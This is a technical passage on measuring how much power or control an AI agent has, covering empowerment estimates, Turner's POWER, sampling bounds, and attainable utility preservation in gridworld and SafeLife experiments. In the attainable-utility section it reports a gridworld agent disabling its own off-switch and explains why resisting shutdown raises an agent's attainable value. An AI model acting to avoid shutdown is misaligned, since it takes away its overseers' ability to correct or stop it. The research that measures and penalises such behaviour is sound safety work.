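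| How much could an agent's choices determine what happens, at best? | Empowerment, in the reactive form if the agent can look before each step |
| How much do this agent's actions tell us about later states? | Effective empowerment |
| How well could an ideal agent do, averaged over a stated distribution of rewards? | POWER |
| How many goals on a stated list could this agent attain, and how reliably? | Individual power |
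| How much does watching the agent reveal about its goal? | Goal revelation |
| Is one situation at least as good as another for every goal? | Inclusion of one set of options in the other, which leaves many pairs unranked |

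## Deciding what counts as a state, an action and a horizon

Computing any of the quantities in the table above requires a list of states and actions. The rules of a board game supply this list, but evaluators have to write their own for a website, and two reasonable lists for the same site can give different results.

Suppose an account page has four buttons. "Refresh" reloads the page. "Accept invitation" gives the user administrator's rights and then reloads the page, which looks the same as before. "Sales report" and "Stock report" are both broken, and each opens an error page that names the report. Each button always has the same effect, so one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes under the evaluator's description.

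| Description of the later state | Outcomes told apart | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Page text plus everything the site stores | 4 | 2 bits |
| Exact page text | 3 (account page, two error messages) | 1.58 bits |
| Page address | 2 (account page, error page) | 1 bit |
| Stored user rights | 2 (ordinary user, administrator) | 1 bit |
| Stored data with a log of every request | 4 | 2 bits |
| Hand-written: kind of page and user's rights | 3 (account page with or without rights, error page) | 1.58 bits |

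The exact text and the hand-written description give the same number, but they count different things. The exact text separates the two error messages but omits the administrator's rights, while the hand-written description includes those rights but treats the two messages as one.

### Merging later states

A state abstraction is a rule for treating different states or observations as the same. If $f(S')$ is the later state after merging, then

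$$I(A;S') = I(A;f(S')) + I(A;S'\mid f(S'))$$

The last term is the information about the action that the exact state provides beyond what the merged state provides. It can't be negative, so merging later states can lower the mutual information but never raise it (the data-processing inequality). The same is true of empowerment, because the action distribution that maximizes mutual information after merging gives at least as much without merging.

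Merging states doesn't change the mutual information if the lost detail doesn't depend on the action. If the site chose the wording of its error message at random, an evaluator could safely treat all the wordings as one state. In the example, the wording depends on the button, so merging the two messages removes 0.42 bits, which most evaluators would want to exclude. Song and colleagues encountered this problem in the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The smaller models made up many kinds of invalid tool calls and received varied error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. As a result, the smaller models scored higher, although no model passed more than 7% of the tasks.

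Leaving out the administrator's rights also removes 0.42 bits, but this merger hides real power. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a merger is harmless. An evaluator can safely merge two states if the difference between them doesn't matter in itself and every action leads from both to the same merged states with the same probabilities. The two error pages pass this test if their only button leads back to the account page. The account pages with and without administrator's rights fail it, because only an administrator can open the settings from there.

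Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the later state includes only the agent's position, five-step empowerment is the same on every square. If it also includes the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, even though the agent can do the same things as before. When the box is fixed in place, including its position changes nothing.

Some researchers write the choice of what counts as a state into the empowerment formula. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix to select which parts of the later state count. In its simulated flock of 125 agents, only an agent's own heading counts, so empowerment measures the agent's control over its direction, not its position.

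### Merging current states

The data-processing inequality is about later states. Merging current states follows different rules, which depend on the quantity.

Merging states can't raise average empowerment. Salge and colleagues report that an agent that can't tell several situations apart has at most the average empowerment it would have if it could. On a form whose "submit" and "cancel" buttons randomly swap places, a user who knows which version is open has 1 bit of empowerment, and a user who doesn't has 0.

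The same problem arises with anything the agent carries. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) built a grid in which a key gives access to extra areas. Their state includes whether the agent holds the key, and the most empowered state is the centre of the room with the key. If they had recorded only the agent's position, each square would have had the same score with or without the key.

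Merging current states can raise the effective empowerment an evaluator calculates. Suppose a site sends staff to a dashboard and customers to a shop, whichever of two buttons they press. Staff always press the left button and customers always press the right. Within each group, the click carries no information about the next page. If the groups are equally large and an evaluator records them as being in the same state, the click appears to carry 1 bit of information, although nobody on the site has any control over the next page. Salge and colleagues accept recorded behaviour as a basis for calculating empowerment only when no common cause influences both the action and the outcome, and here the type of account influences both.

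Including the agent's goal in the state can have an equally large effect in the other direction. For the agent that opens a randomly assigned page from the logged-in page, the estimate drops from 2 bits to 0 if the evaluator's state includes the goal's text, because the action then never varies within a state. The Tower of Hanoi prompt that Song and colleagues use includes the goal next to the current arrangement of disks, so anyone who turns such prompts into states has to decide whether to remove the goal.

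### Turning text into states

Using exact strings as states takes no judgement, but it keeps every difference, including those unrelated to the environment. In the grid prompt of Song and colleagues, each observation starts with the step number, so the same position at step 3 and at step 8 produces two strings. Their browsing prompt repeats the agent's previous action. If an evaluator used that whole prompt as the later state, the estimator could recover the action from the next prompt, and even a useless click would seem to have a distinct effect. The request log in the table causes the same error. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent senses every action it has taken, its empowerment in every state is the logarithm of the number of possible action sequences, so it no longer distinguishes between states.

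Needless detail in exact strings can also raise or lower direct estimates, which are based on how often each state followed each action. If every later string is unique, each one follows exactly one action, and the estimate rises because the action seems to have fully determined what came next. If every current string is unique, the data contain only one action for each, and the estimate is zero.

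Hand-written symbolic states avoid this problem when the designer knows what to include. In the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, the state is which rod holds each disk, so 81 labels cover every case. For a website, the description will leave out administrator rights unless the designer thinks to include them.

Page addresses are easy to log, but a shopping basket page often has the same address whatever is in the basket. Database contents include the basket and the user's permissions, but not text the agent has typed and not yet submitted. The database may also include timestamps and counters that change with every request.

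The remaining option is a learned embedding, in which a neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers. Ideally, descriptions of the same state end up close together. Song and colleagues use 32 numbers for each observation. On websites, they also cut off each observation at 4,096 tokens, so two pages that differ only after that point count as the same.

Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) used an early version of this approach in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*. They compressed images of a pendulum into short vectors and computed empowerment from those vectors. They describe the resulting empowerment map as qualitatively similar to one computed from the pendulum's true equations.

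A learned embedding can also lose an important variable without anyone deciding to drop it. A pendulum's state is its angle and velocity, but a single picture doesn't show the velocity. Das, Karl and colleagues (2019), in *β-DVBF*, trained four models on sequences of such pictures. In the best model, part of the learned state had a correlation of 0.97 with the true velocity. In another, called a Deep Kalman Filter, the correlation was only 0.10. Yet the two models predicted the next picture about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.244 and 0.251. But ten steps ahead, their errors were 0.630 and 0.930. User rights on a website, like velocity, matter later but don't show on the current page, so an evaluator who tests only how well an embedding predicts the next page could easily overlook that it has lost them.

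### Testing embeddings on reworded states

Song and colleagues tested whether their estimator, which learns from embeddings, works when the same state is worded differently. They used a small language model to reword the states of their grid and Tower of Hanoi, so that an empty rod might become a vacant platform or a bare peg. They then compared the results with direct estimates from the original states, which serve as the true values. The table gives the root-mean-square error over states and the mean effective empowerment, both in bits.

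| Method | Grid: error | Grid: mean | Hanoi: error | Hanoi: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation, original states | (reference) | 0.134 | (reference) | 0.295 |
| Direct estimation, reworded states | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
| Learned estimator, original states | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Learned estimator, reworded states | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

Rewording ruined direct estimation in both games. The mean estimates fell most of the way to zero, as one would expect when most current strings occur only once or twice.

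The results for the learned estimator conflict. Rewording did no harm in either game, according to the errors in the main text. But according to the means in the appendix, the estimator underestimated the true value by more than 90% in the reworded Tower of Hanoi and did worse than direct estimation on the same text.

These two Hanoi figures can't come from the same run with the same weighting of states, because a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the gap between the two averages. Here the gap is 0.295 − 0.025 = 0.27 bits, but the error is 0.127. The figures may come from different runs, or one may weight states by how often the agent visited them while the other weights them equally. The other results in the table pass this check.

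There is therefore good evidence that the estimator can handle rewording in the grid, but the evidence for the Tower of Hanoi is unsettled. In their appendix, Song and colleagues describe the estimator as only partly robust and report a substantial loss in the Hanoi game. They suggest that the rewriting may not have preserved the states faithfully enough. One of their examples calls disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". Mistaking one disk for another gives a different legal arrangement, so small errors matter more than they would in loose prose. Anyone who relies on the estimator for text should repeat the test in an environment with known states and report the mean along with the error.

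The grid results also show that an estimate can exceed the limit that the data-processing inequality places on the true mutual information. An embedding of the later state can't contain more information about the action than the state itself does, but the learned estimates exceed the true mean by 11% on the original states and 16% on the reworded ones.

The choice of text encoder, the pretrained network that produces the embeddings, made a moderate difference. On the reworded grid, the smallest of three encoders, MiniLM-L6-v2 (22 million parameters), had the lowest error, at 0.034 bits. E5-Base-v2 (110 million) had an error of 0.045 bits, and E5-Small-v2 (33 million) had an error of 0.054 bits.

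The choice of how much of the encoder to retrain mattered more. With E5-Small-v2 left frozen, the error was 0.107 bits, about 80% of the mean that Song and colleagues were trying to measure. Light adaptation with LoRA, which trains a few small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, reduced the error to 0.056 bits. When they retrained the last two layers or the whole encoder, training collapsed. They think the training objective is too sensitive to the make-up of each batch of examples, and that other settings might prevent the collapse.

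E5-Small-v2 with LoRA appears in both comparisons, once with an error of 0.054 and once with 0.056, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit mean little. It is also unclear how far the ranking carries over to websites, where Song and colleagues used a much larger, 7-billion-parameter encoder because the pages are long, and they had no exact values to check it against.

### Choosing the unit of action

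A language model produces tokens, a browser receives clicks and keystrokes, and other software receives tool calls. Any of these can serve as the action. The information in a combined action is the sum of the information in its parts:

$$I(A_1,A_2;S') = I(A_1;S') + I(A_2;S'\mid A_1)$$

Suppose an agent logs in by typing a username and then a password. Each is right half the time, independently of the other, and the login works only if both are right. If the whole attempt counts as one action, it carries 0.81 bits of information about whether the login succeeds. If each entry counts as its own action, the username carries 0.31 bits and the password adds the other 0.50. If the agent typed the password first, those two values would swap. A low score for one keystroke or click may therefore only mean that its effect depends on a later one.

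Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had an agent find and enter login details on a shop's administration site. Valid passwords scored 0.154 bits on average and invalid ones −0.112 (their estimate can be negative, unlike true mutual information). For usernames, the gap between valid and invalid entries was 0.204 bits and not statistically significant, though the data contained only 22 invalid usernames. They suggest that the username matters less because it has no effect until a correct password follows.

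The unit also affects any average per action. An agent that needs ten tokens to write a command worth 2 bits scores 0.2 bits per token and 2 bits per command. Many tokens are reasoning that the model writes before it acts, and these never reach the environment, which responds only to complete commands. Clicks and tool calls are therefore usually the better unit. Even then, published figures are comparable only if the agents' commands are similar. For example, the browsing agent of Song and colleagues can type text and press Enter in one command, while another agent may need two.

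The largest unit of action is a whole plan, as in the standard fixed-plan form of empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a method called impoverished empowerment that limits the number of plans. It keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, then extends them from the states where they end. Leaving plans out can only lower the capacity. A little noise in the model helps because it favours sequences that end far apart. Without noise, two plans that end on neighbouring squares are worth as much as two that end on opposite sides of the map.

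Ji and colleagues use skills as the input, where each skill is a complete policy, so plans can react along the way. For a language model agent, the natural equivalent is an instruction such as "open the order history", which the agent carries out in as many clicks as it needs. The evaluator can assign these instructions at random, which rules out a common cause like the account type in the example with staff and customers.

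### Choosing a horizon

In a maze, one-step empowerment reflects only the walls next to the agent. In the 10-by-10 maze of Salge and colleagues, the agent can reach every square from every other within 100 steps, so at that horizon empowerment is $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, everywhere. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent can't tell good positions from bad ones. A useful horizon for this maze lies between 1 and 100 steps.

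A longer horizon can partly make up for a poor description of the state. On the account page, the exact text right after the click doesn't show whether the user has become an administrator. With a horizon of two clicks, the user can then open the settings page, where the text shows that the invitation had an effect.

Effective empowerment uses a random delay instead of one fixed horizon, and Ji and colleagues do the same for empowerment. The delay follows a geometric distribution:

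$$P(\tau = k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,k-1}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, about half of the sampled horizons are seven steps or fewer, and one in eight is more than 20. A single number therefore covers both short-term and long-term effects, with the most weight on the short term.

The choice of $\gamma$ can change which states score highest. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in grids where a narrow door joins two areas. In one grid, the highest values at $\gamma = 0.5$ were in the middle of each area, where the agent has the most room to move. At $\gamma = 0.95$ they were at the door, where the agent can enter either area.

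Three details of the random delay also affect the result, and a report should state how the evaluator handled them.

The score depends on whether delays start at one step or at zero. Both Ji and colleagues and Song and colleagues start at zero, so the later state is sometimes the current one. On the logged-in page with its four permanent end pages, an agent that uses all the buttons equally scores 2 bits if delays start at one. If they start at zero, it scores 1.8 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 bit at $\gamma = 0.5$.

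It also matters whether the estimator is given the delay between the action and the later observation. Suppose one button starts a display on red and another starts it on blue, and the display then switches colour at every step. If we know the delay, the colour always identifies the button, which gives 1 bit. If we don't, the mutual information at $\gamma = 0.9$ is only about 0.002 bits. Leaving out the delay merges later states that differ only in their timing, so by the data-processing inequality it can't increase the information. Song and colleagues' definition, written out as a sum, averages over known delays. Their estimator, however, receives only the observation, the action and the later observation, so in an environment like this one it would be estimating the much lower value.

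The third decision is what to do when a sampled delay runs past the end of the recording. In Song and colleagues' data, successful browsing runs averaged 14 to 22 steps, depending on the model and the site. Halfway through an 18-step run, 39% of delays sampled with $\gamma = 0.9$ would run past the last step. The evaluator can sample again, which shortens the horizon near the end of each run, or treat the final page as permanent, which may overstate how long the effects of late actions last.

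There is no general rule for choosing the horizon, but the task sometimes suggests a suitable length. For mobile robots, *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) uses the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed. With a much shorter horizon, a robot about to crash looks as safe as any other, and with a much longer one, all of a robot's sampled paths may end in a collision. For a web agent, a comparable horizon might be the number of commands a typical task takes. Ten tool calls may finish a task, while ten tokens may not complete one click, so the horizon has to match the unit of action.

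### Noise and resolution in continuous worlds

When positions are real numbers, the evaluator also has to decide how finely to distinguish them. If a robot can choose any distance and move exactly that far, its final position could encode a message of any length in its decimal places. Empowerment is then infinite in every state where the robot has any freedom to move.

The usual remedy is to assume some noise. Daubt and Redder add a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to the later state. If the error is small compared with the range the agent can reach, the capacity in one dimension is approximately

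$$\mathcal{E}(s) \approx \max_{p(a)} h(S'\mid s) - \log_2\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)$$

Here $h$ is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Its maximum is the logarithm of the length of the reachable range. The noise appears only in the last term, which is the same for every state.

Suppose a robot can reach any point along a 2-metre stretch from one place and any point along a 4-metre stretch from another. If we assume an error of 1 centimetre, the two places have 5.6 and 6.6 bits of empowerment. If we assume 1 millimetre, they have 8.9 and 9.9. The absolute values depend on the assumed error, but the second place has 1 bit more either way. In a deterministic continuous world, only such differences between states are meaningful, so we can't say that one state has "18% more empowerment" than another.

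Even the differences are reliable only if the noise is small and equal in all states. If the assumed error is much larger than both stretches, both values fall towards zero, and so does their difference. Daubt and Redder drop the noise term and define empowerment as the logarithm of the reachable volume. This value can be negative and depends on the unit of length.

Dividing the space into bins is less safe than adding noise, because it can create differences that aren't in the environment. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the evaluator rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5, a step left rounds to 1 and a step right rounds to 2, but from 1.0 both steps round to 1. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. Any threshold in a hand-written state, such as "more than ten items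 in the basket", can have this effect.

Defining states at high resolution can also make trivial differences count as empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that an agent in a continuous world can have any number of distinguishable skills whose outcomes all lie arbitrarily close together. Empowerment then grows without limit with the number of skills, while any reward that varies smoothly with position stays nearly the same whichever skill the agent picks. A text agent would have the same problem if it could trigger thousands of differently worded versions of the same error message.

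Empowerment estimates also depend on the scale of learned embeddings. Zhao and colleagues assume noise with a standard deviation of 1 in their embedding space, where one unit has no fixed physical meaning. If training had produced vectors twice as long, their empowerment estimates would have been higher throughout.

Adding an arbitrary constant to every state's empowerment doesn't affect comparisons between states, but it matters when empowerment is multiplied by another quantity. To train a simulated drone, Daubt and Redder multiply the reward for approaching the target by $\log(c\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the volume the drone can reach without a collision and $c$ is a constant they choose. Changing $c$ shifts the empowerment of every state by the same amount. Yet over 100 test maps, the drone reached its target 89% of the time with $c = 10$ and 99% of the time with $c = 0.5$, compared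 with 82% for a drone trained without empowerment.

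## Estimating average optimal value with random reward functions

Once an evaluator has chosen the states, actions, discount rate and reward distribution, estimating POWER takes four steps.

1. Draw a reward function from the distribution.
2. Find the optimal values for that reward function, and the best action from the state in question.
3. Take the expected optimal value of the next state after that action, and multiply it by $1-\gamma$.
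4. Repeat for $n$ reward functions and average the results.

Step 3 gives the right quantity because $V^*(s) - R(s)$ equals $\gamma$ times the expected optimal value of the next state.

### How many draws an estimate needs

Turner limits the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities. If every reward lies between $b$ and $c$, the average $\bar X_n$ satisfies

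$$P\big(|\bar X_n - \mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/(c-b)^2}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the right side equals 0.05 at $n = \ln(40)/0.005 \approx 737.8$. So 738 draws are enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states.

Value iteration finds the optimal values of all states at once, so an evaluator can use the same sampled reward functions for every state. To guarantee this accuracy for a billion states simultaneously, the evaluator needs 4,897 samples.

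The bound covers the worst case, and most states need fewer draws. On the logged-in page, the best of four uniform rewards has a standard deviation of 0.16, so about 41 draws give the same accuracy. Comparing states with similar POWER takes more draws. The POWER values of the logged-out and coin-toss pages differ by exactly 0.05, and the bound requires about 3,500 draws to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that both estimates are off by less than half that gap.

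### The cost and bias of solving each draw

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Turner notes that for a fixed discount rate below 1, the time to solve one draw grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, but that is still too slow for the shop's billion states.

In larger worlds, a neural network has to learn the values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained value networks for random rewards in SafeLife, a grid game with billions of states. Each network trained on 1 million steps of play. Their ordinary agent needed about 6 GPU-hours for 5 million steps, so at that speed training 738 networks would take about 890 GPU-hours.

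Learning also introduces errors that more draws can't remove. If the evaluator runs the learned policy and records the reward it collects, the estimate is too low on average, because no policy beats the optimal one. Suppose the learner presses the best button half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. The estimate for the logged-in page falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and for the logged-out page from 0.667 to 0.556. The gap between the pages shrinks by two thirds, because three of the logged-out page's buttons do the same thing, so mistakes there often make no difference.

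Reading the value directly from the network can cause the opposite error. On the advert page, all four buttons are worth the same. If the network's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the four will be about 0.1 too high on average, so the page will score about 0.6 instead of 0.5. An evaluator can compare the predicted value with the reward the policy collects. A large gap shows that something is wrong, but the policy may be far from optimal even if the gap is small.

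### POWER in small gridworlds

In small worlds, value iteration avoids these learning errors. Gladstone AI released POWERplay, an open-source toolkit for estimating POWER in Markov decision processes, after using it for experiments on grids and mazes. The company's researchers drew each cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution and used value iteration to compute the optimal values for each reward function.

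With a discount rate of 0.01, POWER in a maze was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. This agrees with a result in Turner's thesis that, as $\gamma$ approaches 0 in a deterministic world, POWER becomes the average of the best reward among the cells the agent can occupy next. An agent that can also stay put has two such cells at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, which gives limiting POWER values of 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

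At $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest values were at a few cells near the centre of the maze, from which every other cell is fairly close. The same change appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells. A heat map can exaggerate this change if its colour scale is reset to the lowest and highest values at each discount rate. Turner proves that POWER becomes equal in all states as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if the agent can reach every state from every other.

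Changing the discount rate $\gamma$ can also reverse the ranking of two states by POWER. In one of Turner's examples, a state has more POWER than another for a short-sighted agent but less for a far-sighted one. In any finite world, the ranking stops changing once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, but there is no general rule for how close that is.

POWERplay also covers some multi-agent settings, where agents with unrelated final goals still tended to compete over useful positions. Gladstone AI describes its early results as suggestive.

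### Learning one value function for many rewards

Training a separate network for every reward function drawn is wasteful, because the environment is the same each time. Successor features avoid some of this repetition. The designer picks features of states, such as whether an order has gone through, and a network learns to predict the discounted total of each feature that a policy will encounter. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value under that reward is the same weighted sum of these totals.

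Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn the features as well. A forward function $F$ summarises where a policy leads from a given state and action, and a backward function $B$ summarises each state as a destination. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the calculation for a new reward $r$:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[B(s)\,r(s)], \qquad Q^*_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$$

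Here $\rho$ is a distribution of sampled states, $z_r$ is a list of numbers that describes the reward, and $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the optimal value after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After one long training run, each randomly drawn reward function requires only an average and a multiplication.

According to *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), this works in theory for every bounded reward if two conditions hold. $F$ and $B$ must together exactly reproduce the discounted future visits of every policy in the family, and the policy for each $z$ must be optimal for the reward that $z$ describes. Trained networks meet these conditions only approximately.

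The data also limit what the functions can learn. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward representations did better than successor features across a wider range of settings but rely on good exploration. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the functions can make extrapolation errors when they learn from a fixed dataset. This is a serious problem for POWER because it is supposed to include the options an agent has but never uses, and ordinary logs contain little evidence about them.

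The reward distribution matters here too. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that if the distribution of tasks is known, the features should suit it, and that there is no reason to expect forward-backward features to be the best ones. They are especially poorly suited to rewards drawn independently for each state. With a billion states, a list of 100 numbers can retain, on average, only about one ten-millionth of the variation in such a reward. The network would represent almost every such reward as nearly flat, so every state's POWER would come out close to the average reward. The method is better suited to rewards that vary smoothly with a few features.

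### Attainable utility preservation

Another way to save work is to use very few reward functions. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's penalty on changes in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, does this, although its purpose is to restrain an agent rather than to measure its power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the method. In the version for SafeLife, the agent receives

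$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, $Q_i^*$ is the optimal value for the $i$-th of $k$ auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that breaks a machine loses value on every auxiliary reward that involves the machine, so it receives a large penalty.

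The penalty differs from a change in POWER because it takes the absolute change for each reward before averaging, so gains on one goal can't cancel losses on another. Turner's thesis defines a corresponding distance between two situations as the average absolute difference between their optimal values. Two pages that each lead to two end pages of their own both have a POWER of 2/3, but the distance between them on the scale of POWER is 4/15, or 0.267. The distance between the logged-out and logged-in pages is smaller, at 0.248, even though their POWER differs by 0.133. A large penalty therefore doesn't mean that the agent gained or lost power.

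Although the aim is to keep options open, increases in auxiliary value are also penalised, to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. A switched-off agent can pursue nothing, so resisting shutdown raises its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. In the gridworld tests of *Conservative Agency*, an agent penalised only for decreases disabled its off-switch. An agent that was penalised for changes in both directions and planned nine steps ahead did not disable it, and passed the other four tests.

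The planning was necessary because a one-step comparison can miss most of an effect. Suppose an auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling it now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the optimal policy for the auxiliary reward disables the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, 1, even though shutdown would reduce the auxiliary value by about 250.

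Doing nothing is also a questionable standard in some situations. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a driver who takes both hands off the wheel because that seems the least disruptive action.

The gridworld agents used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and in one test five were enough. Both are too few to measure POWER accurately. Turner's bound guarantees an error below 0.25 at 95% confidence with 30 draws, and it gives no useful guarantee with five. The penalty can still work without an accurate average because the agent only needs some warning before it does serious damage.

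### The SafeLife experiments

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife tests whether this works in a much larger world. An agent moves around a grid and builds or removes patterns of living cells, which change according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent's reward ignores the green patterns already on the grid, and damage to them counts as a side effect. The side effect score compares where the green cells are at the end with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

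In levels that contain a source of random new cells, the agent almost never sees the same state twice, so an independent reward for each state would give a learner nothing to generalise from. Turner and colleagues instead collected 100,000 observations from random play, trained an encoder to compress each one into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They trained a value network on this reward for 1 million steps, then trained the agent on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps.

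In a second version, the auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in a shrunken image of the screen (a random projection). The table compares both versions with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Encoder: side effects | Encoder: task reward | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells (append-still-easy) | 28% of baseline | Above baseline | Slightly fewer side effects than baseline, less reward than encoder |
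| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About equal | Same as baseline on both |
| Build patterns, more green cells (append-still) | 63% | Below baseline | Slightly worse than encoder on both |
| Build patterns near random growth (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% | 52% of baseline side effects, same reward as encoder |

The encoder version reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value led to fewer side effects on prune-still-easy and append-still, but also less task reward. On append-spawn, where cells change by themselves, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

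The 28% figure is also less certain than it looks. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy, the default settings left just over half the baseline's side effects. The first comparison used 18 runs and the second used 15, each on a few randomly generated sets of levels. Turner and colleagues say results appeared sensitive to which levels the agent trained on.

In the same runs, they tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards. One worked well, and more than two worked poorly. This surprised them because extra rewards had reduced side effects in the earlier gridworlds.

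### Do optimal values rise and fall together?

Turner and colleagues suggest that one reward was enough because optimal values correlate across reward functions. If destroying a pattern lowers the optimal value for most goals, it will probably lower it for a randomly chosen goal.

The four-page example shows when to expect this. For two independently drawn reward functions, the correlation between their optimal values across the pages is the variance of POWER between pages divided by the total variance. With independent uniform rewards, this is only 0.28, so a single reward function is a poor guide to the others. Adding a fifth page that is worth 0 under every reward function, as shutdown might be, raises the correlation to 0.76. Optimal values correlate strongly when some states are bad for nearly every goal, and a single random reward function can then detect those states. It is much less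 useful for comparing states that suit different goals.

The SafeLife results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The random projection also supplied one arbitrary reward, yet it had little effect on three of the four tasks. The choice of reward therefore matters, perhaps because the encoder's output is easier to learn than the random projection's.

The test with more rewards is also hard to interpret. The encoder apparently still had a single output when the number of rewards varied. If so, the extra rewards were copies or rescaled versions of the first one, with the same optimal policies, so the test would have added networks with their own learning errors but no new goals.

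The way Turner and colleagues drew their rewards could also create some of the correlation. They gave every weight in a random projection a value between 0 and 1, so all the weights are positive and every projection partly measures the screen's brightness. If the pixels varied independently and by equal amounts, two such projections would have a correlation of about 0.75.

Another possible explanation is that the penalty helped the agent learn its task. Turner and colleagues raise this possibility because the penalised agent sometimes learned faster than the ordinary one. To test the correlation directly, an evaluator could train value networks for many different rewards and compare their values state by state. If the values agree, a few sampled rewards are enough to detect large losses. Estimating the size of POWER still requires as many samples as the sampling bound specifies.

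### Choosing the reward distribution

Independent rewards for every state are easy to sample and favour no state in advance. Their main weakness is that the resulting POWER estimate depends on how the evaluator divides the world into states. If each of the three error buttons on the logged-out page showed its own error code, and the evaluator counted these as different states, the page's POWER would rise from 2/3 to 4/5, the same as the logged-in page's.

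Defining rewards on learned features reduces this problem, because similar states receive similar rewards. But goals can then depend only on differences that the features capture. If the encoder doesn't capture a user's permissions, for example, no goal will depend on them.

The table shows the effect of four reward distributions on the example pages. In the first three rows, rewards are independent across end pages. In the last row, pages of the same kind share a reward: the four account pages behind the logged-in page share one, the eight adverts share another, and each remaining end page has its own. Each page's reward, taken alone, is still uniform between 0 and 1.

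| Reward distribution | Logged-out | Logged-in | Advert | Coin-toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| 0 or 1 with equal odds | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| 1 with a 5% chance, otherwise 0 | 0.098 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Uniform, shared by pages of a kind | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.617 |

The second row matches a measure that Tarsney considers for ranking all situations. The measure is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Drawing a random set is the same as giving each outcome a reward of 0 or 1 with equal odds.

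No distribution with independent and identically distributed rewards can reverse the order of these pages. The best of four draws is never worse on average than the best of two. Averaging rewards in pairs, as the coin tosses do, can't increase the benefit of choosing, and the advert page always scores the mean reward. Trying several such distributions would therefore give an evaluator false confidence in the ranking.

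In the last row, the logged-in page drops from first place to a tie for last, because choosing between account pages adds no value when a goal values them all equally. With a mix of goals, the logged-in page stays ahead of the logged-out page only if more than 5/9 of the goals assign different values to the account pages.

An error of 0.05 is small when values lie between 0.5 and 0.8, but in the 5% row it is as large as the advert page's entire POWER. On a real website, where most states interest nobody, the evaluator would need a much smaller error or a way to sample only goals that someone might have.

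### Goals written in language

The natural way to draw such goals for a language model agent is to write them as instructions. Song and colleagues sampled goals to compare empowerment with performance. They drew a random unoccupied square as the goal in their grid and one of the 81 arrangements in the Tower of Hanoi, then averaged the agent's discounted reward across these goals.

This measures how well a particular agent does, so as an estimate of the average optimal value for the same goals, it is biased downward, as it would be with any imperfect policy. However, the agent can attempt a new goal without further training, so each sampled goal requires only one run.

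The tasks supplied with WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites, gave Song and colleagues too few runs, so they had a language model write more goals. They used the extra runs to train their empowerment estimator but left them out of the average reward, which therefore reflects the goals chosen by the people who wrote the benchmark.

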